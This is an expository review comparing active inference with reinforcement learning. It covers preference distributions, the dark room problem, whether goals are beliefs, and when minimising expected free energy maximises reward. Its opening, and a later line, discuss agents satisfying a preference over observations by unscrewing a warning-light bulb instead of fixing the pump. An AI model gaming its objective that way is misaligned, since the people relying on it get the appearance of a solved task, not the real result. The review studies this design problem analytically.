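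Preferences over states avoid this problem. If she prefers a sound pump with probability 0.9, G is 1.363 for removing the bulb and 0.606 for the repair. Reinforcement learning can have the same problem, since a learner rewarded for a dark light would remove the bulb too. In a standard POMDP, however, the reward depends on the hidden state, so the designer must at least name the states that matter. Many designers of active inference agents still choose preferences over observations, because these are easier to specify when a neural network learns its own hidden states.

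### Where the goal comes from

In most reinforcement learning research, the agent's goal comes from a reward signal that a designer has programmed. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, note that researchers who test active inference on reinforcement learning problems commonly treat the reward as one more observation and make high values the preferred ones. When they do, the goal comes from the designer's reward signal in both frameworks.

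A second approach is to stipulate the preferences. *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (Lanillos, Meo and colleagues, 2021) surveys robots whose intentions are encoded as preferences. For an animal, the natural candidates are homeostatic set points, the values at which the body keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar. Suppose the preferred body temperature follows a bell curve centred on 37 degrees with a standard deviation of half a degree. The log probability then falls from its peak with the square of the error, by 2 nats at one degree from the set point and 8 nats at two degrees. In control engineering, this is called a quadratic cost. The set point and the standard deviation together fix the goal and its scale.

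A third option is to let the agent learn its preferences. Sajid and colleagues tested this in their 2019 comparison of active inference with reinforcement learning, using a simulated frozen lake with holes in the ice and a Frisbee to retrieve. They removed all the agent's preferences, so that it only explored, and then let it learn preferences from the outcomes it encountered. Depending on its experience, an agent could learn to seek either the Frisbee or the holes.

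*Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, 2021) later extended the method to agents with neural networks. The agent first learns a model of its surroundings from random behaviour, and the researchers then freeze the network. The agent starts with one imaginary count for each state or reward outcome, so it prefers them all equally. After each episode, it adds to the counts of whatever it encountered. With two possible outcomes and a learning rate of 1, encountering outcome A six times and outcome B twice would change the counts from (1, 1) to (7, 3), and the average preferences from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.3). To plan its next episode, the agent draws its preferences at random from a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over probability distributions), which narrows as the counts grow.

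These agents were tested on a version of the frozen lake without rewards and in a three-dimensional room with coloured tiles. When the map stayed the same, the agents formed precise preferences, and on the lake they kept to a small area. When the map kept changing, their preferences stayed uncertain and they continued to explore. Since the networks' weights were fixed, the difference in behaviour came from the preferences alone.

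Such an agent learns to prefer what is familiar, and acting on its preferences makes those things more familiar. The paper acknowledges that preferences formed this way may conflict with objective goals, and gives kleptomania as an example. Learning preferences this way may be a plausible model of habit, but it gives a designer little control over what the agent comes to prefer. In 2022, Jin Young Shin, Cheolhyeong Kim and Hyung Ju Hwang proposed that an agent should learn its preferences from experts instead. The experts then provide the outside standard that a reward signal would otherwise provide.

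### Soft, hard and shaped preferences

Torresan and colleagues tested how much the form of a preference distribution matters when the final goal stays the same. Their agents had to cross a three-by-three grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. The agents could see which tile they were on but had to learn where each move led, and they had no record of their past actions. They considered all 256 sequences of four moves, six of which reach the goal.

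The preference distributions differed in two ways. A hard preference put nearly all the probability on a single tile, while a soft preference spread it according to distance from that tile. A shaped preference had a different target for each time step, marking a route to the goal, while an unshaped preference used the final tile as the target at every step. For each of the four combinations, ten agents trained for 200 episodes of five steps.

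| | Shaped | Unshaped |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | All ten agents reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards | Slower learning, then a sharp drop around episode 50 and a recovery; 14.2% of time at the goal |
| Soft | Slower learning, with occasional failures even after episode 17 | A similar drop and recovery; 15% of time at the goal |

In both unshaped groups, at least 60% of the agents reached the goal in most of the later episodes. The percentages of time look low because the shortest route takes four moves, so an agent can spend only the last of the five steps on the goal tile. The gap between 14.2% and 15% is too small to mean much with ten agents in each group.

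Agents with shaped preferences settled on one route and learned less about the rest of the grid than the unshaped agents, which found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the unshaped agents might cope better if something blocked a path, but they did not test this.

Without shaping, some sequences that miss the goal came to have a lower G than sequences that reach it. Torresan and colleagues trace this to the risk term. Suppose a hard preference gives 0.992 to the goal tile and 0.001 to each of the other eight. A sequence that the agent knows will reach the goal passes through three other tiles first, each with a KL divergence of 6.91, for a total of 20.7. The agent may consider all nine tiles equally likely at each step of a sequence it has hardly tried. The KL divergence is then only 3.94 per step, or 15.8 over four steps, so the risk term favours this sequence over the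 one known to reach the goal.

A reward maximiser would not make this mistake. If the reward is the log of the preferred probability, the known route has a reward of −20.7 and the unfamiliar sequence has an expected reward of −24.6. Both calculations use the same preferences, but the KL divergence also favours uncertain outcomes. Torresan and colleagues see a benefit in this, because it gives the agent an additional incentive to try new actions. Their agents still mostly reached the goal because they summed the probabilities of all the sequences that began with the same move, and the successful sequences together had more probability than the rest.

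Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying a preference distribution amounts to designing a reward function. They draw a reasonable parallel in which hard preferences correspond to sparse rewards, soft preferences to dense rewards, and shaped preferences to the intermediate rewards that reinforcement learning researchers use to guide an agent. However, the experiment was very small, with a grid of nine tiles, and included no reinforcement learning agent.

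### Flexibility, and doubt about the goal

Some advocates of active inference claim more for preference distributions than this. Sajid and colleagues correctly argue that basic reinforcement learning has no natural way to learn behaviour without a reward function. But the 2021 paper on learned preferences lists many reinforcement learning methods that reward an agent for novelty, information gain or curiosity, so the absence of an outside reward does not separate the frameworks. A reward can also vary over time, as a shaped preference does. Preference distributions are most clearly more flexible when a goal fixes a probability, but they require normalisation and a choice of scale.

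*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (De Vries, 2026) also claims that active inference avoids the difficulty of designing a reward function, because the agent always minimises the same free energy and can learn its preferences from experience. But free energy is the same for every task only because the task is specified in the agent's model instead. For most of the paper, De Vries assumes that an engineer specifies the preferences, and the engineer of a cleaning robot must still define what counts as clean.

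The second claim is that a standard reinforcement learner has no principled way to resolve doubt about whether its reward is correct, because the reward is not part of its inference. De Vries grants that Bayesian reinforcement learning and POMDP methods can represent uncertainty, which weakens the claim considerably. Wei describes Bayesian reinforcement learning as a POMDP whose hidden state consists of unknown facts about the environment, and the reward can be one of those facts.

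Suppose it is the operator's last day and the pump is faulty. She thinks her employer is equally likely to pay her 2 for running it or fine her 6. Repairing it earns 0, and a phone call to find out costs 0.5. Without the call, running the pump is worth −2 on average, so she would repair it and earn 0. With the call, she would run the pump only if she will be paid for it, so she would earn 2 half the time and 0 otherwise. That averages 1, or 0.5 after the cost of the call. Maximising expected reward is therefore enough to make her call, provided that in her model the reward is uncertain and the call is informative.

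De Vries is right about an agent that takes a fixed reward formula for granted, since no observation can lead it to doubt the formula. The same is true of an active inference agent with a fixed preference distribution. Either agent can doubt its goal only if the designer represents the goal as a hidden variable, and what the agent then learns depends on what it treats as evidence. The agents that count their own experiences are uncertain about their preferences, but their counts contain no information about what a designer wanted.

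Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the behaviour of a person who is presumably pursuing it. It often assumes that people choose an option with probability proportional to exp(β × reward), where β measures how precisely they choose. Under this assumption, choices depend only on the product of β and the reward, so they don't determine the reward's scale. Someone who cares little about the outcome but chooses precisely can behave just like someone who cares a great deal but chooses erratically.

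## Can a goal be a kind of belief?

Decision theory separates what an agent thinks likely from what it wants. The philosopher David Lewis wrote that "any values can go with any credences" (degrees of belief). Leading advocates of active inference hold instead that an agent acts to bring about what it already, in some sense, expects. In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020), Yon, Heyes and Press quote three of them as seeing "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions".

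The opposing view is the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, which holds that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. Philosophers say that beliefs and desires differ in their direction of fit. An agent should change a belief that doesn't match the world, whereas a desire that doesn't match the world gives the agent a reason to change the world.

Doing without desires is attractive partly for technical reasons. An engineer normally gives a controller a model of the system and a separate cost function. In a 2012 paper subtitled "optimal control without cost functions", Karl Friston, Spyridon Samothrakis and Read Montague built the cost function into the agent's prior beliefs about how states follow one another and where they end up. A costly state becomes one the agent considers itself unlikely to enter, and standard Bayesian inference can then find the actions.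 The conversion is easy because log probability can serve as reward, but it leaves open whether these priors are the same beliefs the agent uses to perceive the world.

A goal could be a kind of belief if the agent has a single model that is biased towards good outcomes. Alternatively, the agent could have one distribution for what it predicts and another for what it prefers, and compare the two. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) argues that both supporters and critics have confused these two theories.

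### One model that expects the best

Suppose a hungry rat correctly estimates a 0.02 chance of finding food in its cage's feeder in the next hour. If it has only this model and acts to avoid surprise, it has no reason to move, because an hour without food has a surprise of just 0.02 nats.

The usual answer is that the rat's model is optimistic. If the rat expects food each hour with probability 0.95, an hour without food has a surprise of 3.0 nats, which the rat can avoid in future by finding food. But it can also reduce the surprise by learning to expect food less often. If its expectation carries the weight of 20 past hours, 19 of them with food, then 20 more hours without food lower the expectation to 19/40, or 0.475, and weaken the rat's motive to find food. If the expectation carries the weight of 2,000 hours, the same experience lowers it only to 0.94, so the rat stays motivated but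 remains badly wrong about the feeder.

To behave sensibly, the rat must keep expecting to eat while learning that the feeder is empty and that there is grain in the barn next door. The theory has to explain why evidence changes some beliefs but not others. Its advocates do this with precision, the inverse of variance, which determines how much weight a signal gets. Suppose the rat predicts a stomach fullness of 10 and senses a fullness of 2. If the prediction has a precision of 1 and the senses have a precision of 9, the weighted average is 2.8, and the rat recognises that it is hungry. If the precisions are swapped, the average is 9.2, so the prediction hardly changes and the mismatch with the senses persists until the rat eats.

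The second rat has a motive to eat, but it also believes that it is nearly full. Yon and colleagues make the general objection that giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence against it, so a prediction that works as a desire cannot also work as a belief that responds to evidence. Reaching for a mug raises the same difficulty. According to active inference, the brain predicts that the hand is already at the mug and gives little weight to signals that it is not, and reflexes make the prediction true by moving the hand. Yet people can correct a reach when something disturbs it midway, which suggests that they perceive where the hand is.

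Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but they doubt that this is true of every level. A defender of active inference could say that one level holds the stubborn prediction while another tracks where the hand actually is. That would solve the problem, but only by giving the first level the job of a desire and the second the job of a belief.

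Yon and colleagues also cite drug addiction, in which people can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel compelled to take it. This counts against equating desire with expectation, but it also counts against any theory that equates utility with expected pleasure. It therefore supports separate mechanisms for desire and expectation more than it supports decision theory.

In 2020, the philosopher Colin Klein raised a related problem about learning, which Junker and colleagues recount. Suppose the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" is what makes someone drink. It must resist ordinary evidence, or a long period of thirst would count against it. But it must change when she learns that the tap water is contaminated. The prediction could have exceptions built in, but it would need one for almost every circumstance she might meet. If her desires are separate from her beliefs, she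 can come to want tap water less.

The philosopher Andy Clark defends the single model in *Beyond desire?* and treats desires as webs of prior beliefs. On his account, a desire is a prediction of what the agent would observe if it acted, and precision determines how strongly the prediction motivates the agent. In *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024) also favour the idea that some predictions take priority over others. In the water example, the drinker could reduce the precision of her prediction when she hears about the contamination. But she must reduce it because drinking the water would be bad for her, not because drinking it has become improbable. The lower precision can record that judgement but does not explain how she makes it.

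### The dark room

If agents act to avoid surprise, it is unclear why they don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this puzzle as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Thornton, the information theorist, presents it as a dilemma. If surprise depends only on how often different sensations occur, an agent should choose the least stimulating place. If it depends on how the agent interprets its sensations, and any interpretation is allowed, the dark room is no longer a problem, but the theory seems true by definition.

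Friston replies that the entropy of an agent's sensations differs from their average surprise under the agent's model. Suppose a forest animal's model gives darkness a probability of 0.1. In a cave that is always dark, its sensations have zero entropy, but each has a surprise of 2.30 nats. In a forest that is dark a tenth of the time, both the entropy and the average surprise are 0.325 nats. The forest is less predictable than the cave, but it surprises this animal less on average. A cave animal whose model gives darkness a probability of 0.99 would have a surprise of only 0.01 nats in the cave. Friston points out that such animals exist. He accepts that his answer is a tautology and compares it to the one in natural selection, where animals exist because they are fit and are fit because they exist.

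This refutes the claim that every agent that minimises surprise must seek the dark. But whether an animal seeks the dark then depends entirely on its model, and Friston's distinction does not explain why the forest animal's model would persist through a long stay in the cave. Clark worries in the dialogue that the principle is "a little bit too accommodating", because it fits so many ways of life. He considers it an empirical question how much of the human mind the principle explains.

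Predictive coding is a theory in which the brain compares its predictions with incoming signals and passes on the errors. In *What do predictive coders want?* (2018), Klein argues that the theory's solutions to the dark room problem are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable. He allows that the free energy principle might avoid the problem, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false.

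*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) attributes the whole problem to a misunderstanding of the word "surprise". It appeals to priors that natural selection could have provided, such as an aversion to low blood sugar, which would give the animal a reason to leave. But an inherited aversion that persists whatever the animal experiences is very close to what a Humean means by a desire.

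Expected free energy (G) gives an agent another reason to leave a dark room. Suppose the agent likes light and darkness equally. Staying in a room that is certain to be dark has a G of 0.693 nats. Opening a door has a G of zero if light and darkness are equally likely behind it and seeing either would settle a question about which the agent was completely undecided. The agent minimises G, so it would open the door out of curiosity alone. Once it had nothing left to learn, only its preferences could keep it out of the dark. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) attributes the solution to expected free energy combined with prior preferences.

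### Two distributions

The hungry rat's problem disappears if its preferences are separate from its predictions. Suppose it predicts food with probability 0.02 if it stays in the cage and 0.6 if it goes to the barn, and its preference distribution assigns food a probability of 0.95. Because the rat can see whether there is food, G consists only of the risk term, which is 2.84 nats for staying and 0.56 for going. The rat goes to the barn because G is lower there, and it doesn't have to believe that the feeder is full.

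Most computer models of active inference store the probabilities of observations in each state in one matrix, the transitions between states in a second, and preferences in a third. The first two have standard learning rules, while the third usually stays fixed. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers to see red but finds only blue wherever it goes. It learns to expect blue but still prefers red. They conclude that the agent has separate beliefs and desires, so Humeans can accept this version of the theory.

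Some of the theory's developers describe it differently. The 2015 paper that introduced expected free energy defined preferred outcomes as those an agent expects in advance to bring about through its behaviour. The 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston says the agent implicitly believes it will realise its preferences, and presents this as replacing value with prior belief. Junker and colleagues reply that how the agent uses such a technical "belief" determines whether it works as a belief or a desire in the ordinary sense.

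The rat example shows that the textbook's description is partly right. A softmax over the rat's two scores gives a 91% probability of going to the barn, and active inference treats this as the rat's belief about what it will do. The rat therefore expects to pursue its goal, and this belief depends on its preferences. But it is less confident of achieving the goal. Combining the belief with the rat's other predictions gives food a probability of about 0.55, well below the preferred 0.95.

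The separation is less clear when an agent learns its preferences. Junker and colleagues argue that a Humean agent needs independent rules for updating its beliefs and its desires. Sajid and colleagues designed agents that learn preferences by counting their experiences, and these agents do not fully meet this condition. Suppose the red-loving agent learned in the same way, starting with nine counts for red and one for blue. After eight blue observations, it would have nine of each and no longer prefer either colour. It would still store its beliefs and preferences separately, but the same evidence would change both.

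Junker and colleagues conclude that the theory is simpler with only predictions, but that this makes it hard to explain how agents learn what to value. Adding separate preferences allows the theory to explain more, but it can then no longer be said to eliminate desires.

### Is it utility under another name?

Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, asks why utility should have anything to do with probability. Someone born into poverty may correctly expect to go without basic goods, but this gives her no reason to want to go without them. The usual defence of the link is that ancestors who spent much time in bad states left fewer descendants, so evolution may have equipped us to treat such states as improbable. But what was typical of successful ancestors does not tell a poor person what to predict about tomorrow, so she still needs a predictive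 distribution that differs from her preferences.

Gershman concludes that planning as inference, which uses log probability as utility, is a "notational variant" of Bayesian decision theory as long as the theorist can choose probabilities to match the utilities. The predictions of the two theories can differ if the probabilities and utilities do not match, or if the change of notation leads to different approximations or a different implementation in the brain. The equivalence does not cover the epistemic term, which changed the pump operator's choice of gauge.

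Gershman and Nathaniel Daw had considered a weaker connection in a 2012 chapter called "Perception, Action and Utility: The Tangled Skein". Decision theory divides the brain's task into inferring the state of the world and tracking the utility of actions. They reviewed research on the brain's algorithms that casts doubt on such a clean division. But beliefs and utilities can influence each other without being the same thing. The pump operator might inspect the pump more carefully if a breakdown would be expensive, so the stakes would affect how accurate her belief was, but a higher repair bill would not be evidence that the pump was faulty.

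### Byrnes and the published reply

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, objects that describing everything as prediction makes simple systems harder to understand. One can describe a thermostat as predicting a constant temperature and using the heater to make its prediction come true. Byrnes asks what would happen if its spring were sticky, or if the heater came on only when two thermostats both called for heat. He expects people to answer easily if they think of the thermostat as a feedback controller, and to struggle if they think of it as making predictions. He also contrasts the thermostat with a weather-forecasting computer, which produces a signal designed to match a future one. In his view, using "prediction" for both obscures the fact that the human cortex can build and consult a model and a thermostat cannot.

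Byrnes also argues that an agent can see from an observation what it should have predicted, but when an action fails, nothing directly shows which action would have worked. He infers that the brain must use at least partly different algorithms for perceiving and acting, even if a single equation covers both. This argument is persuasive for an agent that learns to act by trial and error. It applies less directly to the planners described so far, which learn a model from their prediction errors and calculate which action to take.

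*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) defends the unified description. It grants that perception and action usually have separate implementations, but argues that they must be studied together because each shapes the other. Byrnes gives the example of a lizard that seeks warmth when cold, and the reply argues that scientists should find out which algorithm best predicts the lizard's behaviour rather than assume that reinforcement learning is the natural description. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that describing the thermostat in terms of prediction would help anyone understand it.

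The respondent also admits to finding the step from the free energy principle to active inference unconvincing, and prefers to treat active inference as inspired by the principle rather than derived from it. On this view, the agent's preferences are an assumption of the theory, as rewards are in reinforcement learning. The respondent still maintains that "goals are just beliefs about the future".

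In December 2024, after the reply appeared, Byrnes added that people can want something without expecting it and expect something without wanting it. He considers this deeply incompatible with the foundations of active inference. It is a serious problem for the single optimistic model, but if the rat has separate distributions for what it wants and what it expects, it can want food in its cage without expecting any.

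### Ngo's comparison

In 2025 Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher, compared expected utility maximisation and active inference as general theories of agency and found neither sufficient. One of his complaints about expected utility maximisation is that it treats beliefs and goals as entirely separate, although agents build both from the same concepts. If the pump operator discovered that "faulty" covered two unrelated defects, she might have to revise both her beliefs about the pump and her goals for it.

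Ngo also finds the theory too inflexible for agents that combine several interests. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get, and they form a single agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. Whoever's utility has more weight gets all the cake, and if the weights are equal, the agent does not care how the cake is divided. No choice of weights makes it prefer an even split. A defender can reply that, with such utilities, both would accept a coin toss for the whole cake. Ngo answers that the loser would have a strong incentive to back out.

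Active inference does better on shared concepts, because it expresses beliefs and goals as distributions over the same variables. Ngo thinks it lacks an account of strategic interaction between parts of an agent that want different things. For example, precision weights can determine which of two conflicting predictions prevails, but a part that reported its own precision could gain by exaggerating it. He suggests developing the theory with prediction markets, auctions and voting. But his point about concepts does not require beliefs and goals to be the same. The agent that prefers red uses the same concept of red in its predictions and its preferences, and the two still differ.

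### Which disagreements would change behaviour?

Some of these disputes are only about description. Calling the logarithm of a preference distribution a utility or a prior does not change an agent's choices if the agent uses it in the same way. Similarly, saying that a thermostat "predicts" 20 degrees does not change how it behaves.

Other disputes lead to different predictions. Suppose the rat spends months locked in a cage with an empty feeder. If it has a single model that learns, it should gradually expect less food and search less when someone opens the door. If its optimistic prediction is too precise to revise, it should search eagerly but still be surprised each time it finds the feeder empty. If it has separate preferences that stay fixed, it should search just as eagerly but no longer be surprised by the empty feeder. If it learns its preferences by counting its experiences, it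 should stop being surprised and also come to care less about food.

Precision weighting can also be tested. If wanting something means giving less weight to evidence that one lacks it, a stronger desire should make people worse at perceiving what they are trying to change. If beliefs and preferences are instead separate distributions, a person reaching for a mug could want it more and still see exactly where her hand was, and she might even look more carefully.

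## When does minimising expected free energy also maximise reward?

An active inference agent can earn as much reward as any other agent if its preference distribution is derived from the reward function, its preferences are sharp enough, and its plans account for what it will observe later. Da Costa and colleagues prove this for finite-horizon MDPs. The standard form of active inference does not account for later observations, and it can lose reward when it has to plan two or more steps ahead.

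### Preferences sharp enough to leave only reward

The proof requires four assumptions. The agent knows the transition probabilities and the rewards, and it infers states exactly. Its preference distribution is proportional to exp(β × reward), and the inverse temperature β goes to infinity (the zero-temperature limit).

In an MDP, expected free energy (G) is the KL divergence from predicted to preferred state trajectories. Substituting the exponential preferences gives

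G(plan) = −β × E[total reward] − H[future states] + constant

The constant is the same for all plans of the same length. As β grows, the reward term grows with it and the entropy term does not change. A plan that is certain to earn 1 has a lower G than a coin toss between two states worth 0.9 each once β exceeds 0.693/0.1, or 6.93. With 100 states and 15 steps, the entropy cannot exceed 15 × log 100 = 69 nats, so a β of about 700 is enough to give the best action sequence the lowest G, provided that it earns at least 0.1 more than the next best.

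Da Costa and colleagues find the best plan at each finite β and only then take the limit as β goes to infinity. If β were infinite from the start, the preference distribution would give zero probability to every state except the most rewarding ones. Any plan that might pass through another state would then have an infinite G, so the agent could not tell a plan that nearly always succeeds from one that always fails.

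When several plans earn the same expected reward, the agent takes the one with the highest entropy of future states. Da Costa and colleagues describe this as keeping options open. That seems too favourable, because once the agent has fixed its sequence of actions, the remaining entropy comes from chance in the environment and not from choices it still has. Offered a certain reward of 0.5 or a coin toss between 0 and 1, this agent would toss the coin because the result is harder to predict.

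Very little in the argument is specific to active inference. Any bounded term added to β × reward would also become negligible as β grows, even one that favoured predictable outcomes. The agent maximises reward in the limit because the other terms in G then only break ties between equally rewarding options.

### Why two steps are harder than one

The standard scheme scores only fixed action sequences and takes the first action with the highest total probability. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the limit this is Bellman optimal for a horizon of one step. It is not Bellman optimal in general for longer horizons.

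In a small example of what goes wrong, an agent acts twice. If it starts with action a, it lands in state x or y with equal probability. In x, following with action L earns 1 and R earns nothing, and in y the rewards are swapped. If it starts with action b, it is certain to earn 0.6 whatever it does next.

| Plan | Expected reward | G at β = 10, without the constant |
|---|---|---|
| a, then L | 0.5 | −5.69 |
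| a, then R | 0.5 | −5.69 |
| b, then L or R | 0.6 | −6.00 |
| a, then L in x or R in y | 1.0 | −10.69 |

The last plan is the best, but an open-loop planner never evaluates it because it isn't a fixed sequence of actions. Each fixed sequence beginning with a is right in one state and wrong in the other, so the open-loop planner takes b and earns 0.6. A closed-loop planner takes a and earns 1.

Da Costa and colleagues also prove in a lemma that the action sequence with the lowest G maximises expected reward in the limit. The example is consistent with this, because b followed by either action is the best *fixed* sequence. A Bellman optimal policy, however, must do at least as well as every other policy, including those that respond to the state.

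Replanning after each observation does not solve the problem. The agent would correctly choose L if it reached x, but it never gets there because it has already valued a at only 0.5 and chosen b.

Weaker preferences would help this agent. At any β below 6.93, the entropy term makes the agent prefer a to b, because a's result is less predictable. The agent then takes a, sees which state it is in, replans and earns 1, compared with 0.6 at β = 10. Stronger preferences bring the standard scheme closer to the best fixed sequence but, in this case, further from the best policy.

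The failure depends on uncertainty about what the agent will find. If the result of every action is certain and the agent knows its starting state, it gains nothing by observing each result before choosing its next action, so the best fixed sequence is as good as the best policy. In the limit, that sequence also dominates the softmax. Da Costa and colleagues expect the recursive scheme to "vastly outperform" the standard one in most reward maximisation tasks, but their theorems don't establish how often the difference matters.

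### Sophisticated inference

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, developed a recursive form of active inference that can find the missing plan. They took the word "sophisticated" from economics, where it describes having beliefs about one's own or other people's beliefs. A sophisticated agent predicts what would happen if it took an action, as a standard agent does, but also what it would then believe and what it would do next given that belief.

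The pump operator can illustrate the algorithm. The light is on and she puts the chance of a fault at 0.8.

1. She takes one possible action, such as running the pump, and predicts tomorrow's state. She adds up the risk term and the ambiguity for that day.
2. She lists what she might observe. The light will be on with probability 0.68 and off with probability 0.32.
3. She works out the belief she would hold in each case. The chance of a fault would be 0.94 if the light were on and 0.5 if it were off.
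4. From each of these beliefs, she scores every action for the following day in the same way, and continues until she reaches her planning horizon.
5. She then works back. At each belief, she uses the scores to decide how probable each later action is, averages over those actions and over the possible observations, and adds the result to the score of the action that led there.

With two actions and two observations, the tree has four branches after one day and 64 after three.

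In an MDP, the recursion is

G(a | s) = D_KL[next state ‖ preferred state] + E[G(next action | next state)]

Da Costa and colleagues assume that each later action is one that minimises G. They prove that, as β goes to infinity, this recursion coincides with backward induction and is therefore Bellman optimal on any finite horizon. The proof is itself an induction. The last decision is a one-step problem, which the agent solves correctly, and each earlier decision then becomes a one-step problem whose later consequences are already settled. (One line of the proof subtracts the entropy where it should add it, but the entropy drops out of the limit, so the result still holds.)

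In the two-step example, the recursion first selects L in x and R in y, then compares the agent's possible first moves. G is 0.4β + 0.693 lower for action a than for b, so the agent takes a at any positive β.

Friston and colleagues use a softmax for later actions instead of strictly minimising expected free energy, so their agent allows for its own future mistakes. At β = 2, it expects to choose the right second action 88% of the time and values action a as though it earned a reward of 0.88. The two versions agree as β goes to infinity.

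For POMDPs, Da Costa and colleagues prove that the action sequence with the lowest G maximises expected reward in the limit if inference is exact. If several sequences maximise expected reward, the agent now chooses the one with the highest entropy of future states minus ambiguity. They state without a separate proof that the recursive scheme is optimal in POMDPs too. This looks sound, because one can repeat the backward induction over beliefs. With finitely many actions and observations, an agent can reach only finitely many beliefs within a finite horizon, and both entropy and ambiguity are bounded.

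The POMDP result concerns rewards for hidden states. If the operator's preferences were about the warning light, a higher β would only strengthen her preference for the light to be off, which she could satisfy by unscrewing the bulb.

### The cost of the tree

Paul, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *On efficient computation in active inference*, estimated how many calculations planning would take for a problem with eight actions, 100 hidden states and 15 steps. There are 8^15, or about 35 trillion, action sequences, and scoring them all takes about 3.5 × 10^15 calculations. Searching the full tree in sophisticated inference takes (100 × 8)^15, or about 3.5 × 10^43. Sophisticated inference is the better planner, but it is even less practical than scoring every action sequence unless it can skip most of the tree.

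Friston and colleagues prune the tree by abandoning a branch when the probability of an action or its outcome falls below a threshold such as 1/16. They tested this on a simulated rat in a maze of 64 locations, some of which gave mild shocks. The rat knew where the shocks were and preferred locations closer to the centre. When it planned one or three moves ahead, it got stuck behind a barrier of shock locations near its target. When it planned four moves ahead, it found the shortest path, which was eight moves long and at times led away from the centre.

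A four-move plan has about 10^10 potential paths by their count, and the program evaluated several hundred of them. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of pruning, because the 10^10 figure includes jumps between any two locations. If every move succeeds, five actions allow only 5^4 = 625 different four-move sequences.

Pruning also removes the guarantee of optimality. Suppose an action has a 5% chance of leading to a state where every next move gives a reward of −100, and otherwise leads to a reward of 1. Its expected reward is −4.05. A search that doesn't expand states with a probability below 1/16 leaves out the −100 and estimates the action's value at about 1.

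Pruning actions conflicts with the zero-temperature limit in particular, because the theorem needs a high β, and a high β makes the search prune actions over small losses of immediate reward. Before the program has searched the deeper branches, it can score an action only by its immediate G. With two actions available, the probability of one falls below the 1/16 threshold when its immediate G is more than 2.71 nats worse than the other's. At β = 30, the program therefore prunes any action that sacrifices 0.1 of immediate reward, however much it would earn later.

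### Working backwards

Dynamic programming avoids the tree by storing results. Many branches pass through the same state at the same time, and in an MDP the best continuation is the same for all of them. Paul and colleagues start from the last time step, calculate G for each action in each situation, and use that table to calculate the table for the step before. In their example, each table has 800 entries, which makes 12,000 for all 15 steps. For an MDP, the method is the recursion described above with a softmax over later actions, so the optimality result also holds for it in the limit.

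Their method also handles POMDPs, but it loses information because its table has entries for observations, not beliefs. Suppose the operator starts from even odds. She should put the chance of a fault at 0.2 if the light is off on the first morning, but at 0.5 if it is on that morning and off the next. A table that uses only today's light gives the same action in both cases. A full table of beliefs would be exact but could be as large as the tree, so much of the method's speed in a POMDP comes from giving up exactness.

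Paul and colleagues also reduce how far ahead the agent needs to plan. A rat that prefers only the goal state has no reason to favour any move until its plans reach the goal, which takes eight steps in their example grid. If it also prefers states near the goal, planning four steps ahead can be enough. They propose learning these preferences with a rule adapted from Z-learning, Emanuel Todorov's control theory method. The rule moves each observation's desirability towards exp(reward) times the desirability of the next observation. If each step has a reward of −1 and the goal has a desirability of 1, a state one step away settles at 0.37, two steps away at 0.14 and three steps away at 0.05, so the learned preferences serve as a value function.

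### Closed-loop plans without a tree

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) obtains closed-loop plans from variational inference by adding two kinds of factor to the agent's model. One kind encodes the agent's preferences. The other, called epistemic priors, favours actions with varied results and states that produce clear observations. Minimising an ordinary variational free energy for this enlarged model then amounts to minimising G plus a complexity penalty. The paper presents this as restoring the link between planning and the free energy principle, a link that Millidge and colleagues had disputed. But the agent's information-seeking now comes from the epistemic priors, which researchers still have to add.

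*Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) examines when such an agent plans in a closed loop. This depends on the form of the distribution the agent fits to future states and actions. In the two-step example, a joint distribution can give half its probability to "x, then L" and half to "y, then R". Dividing the probability of "x, then L" by the probability of x gives the rule "in x, choose L". If the agent must treat states and actions as independent, it has to give L the same probability in both states, so it is wrong half the time.

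Nuijten and de Vries tested this in a simulated maze with five locations in a ring, two of which might be the goal. The correct goal gives a reward of 1, a wrong location gives −1 and a safe exit gives 0.33. The agent can visit a cue that reveals the goal, but it then lands at a random location, so its next move has to depend on where it lands. The agent can also use a separate control to adjust how reliably its moves work. Each method had 100 attempts.

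| Method | Reached the correct goal | Visited the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic priors, actions can depend on states | 98% | 100% |
| Sophisticated inference | 95% | 100% |
| Standard active inference | 12% | 55% |
| Epistemic priors, actions independent of states | 1% | 100% |
| No epistemic priors, corrected for uncontrollable chance | 44% | 0% |
| No epistemic priors, no correction | 0% | 0% |

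The agent in the fourth row always collected the information but almost never used it, because its plans could not make later actions depend on what it found. The results of the first two methods are statistically indistinguishable, which supports the claim that a tree search is only one way to represent a closed-loop plan. Nuijten and de Vries do not claim that their method is faster, and a test in one small maze with a planning horizon of three steps could not show whether it is.

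The last two rows are weaker evidence that a reward maximiser needs epistemic priors. The corrected method earned −0.12 on average although the safe exit was worth 0.33, so it was not maximising expected reward. A likely reason is that it planned later actions as though the agent would know the goal's location whether or not it had visited the cue. A planner that tracked the agent's beliefs correctly would predict that visiting the cue makes a reward of 1 almost certain.

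### Moderate preferences and unknown worlds

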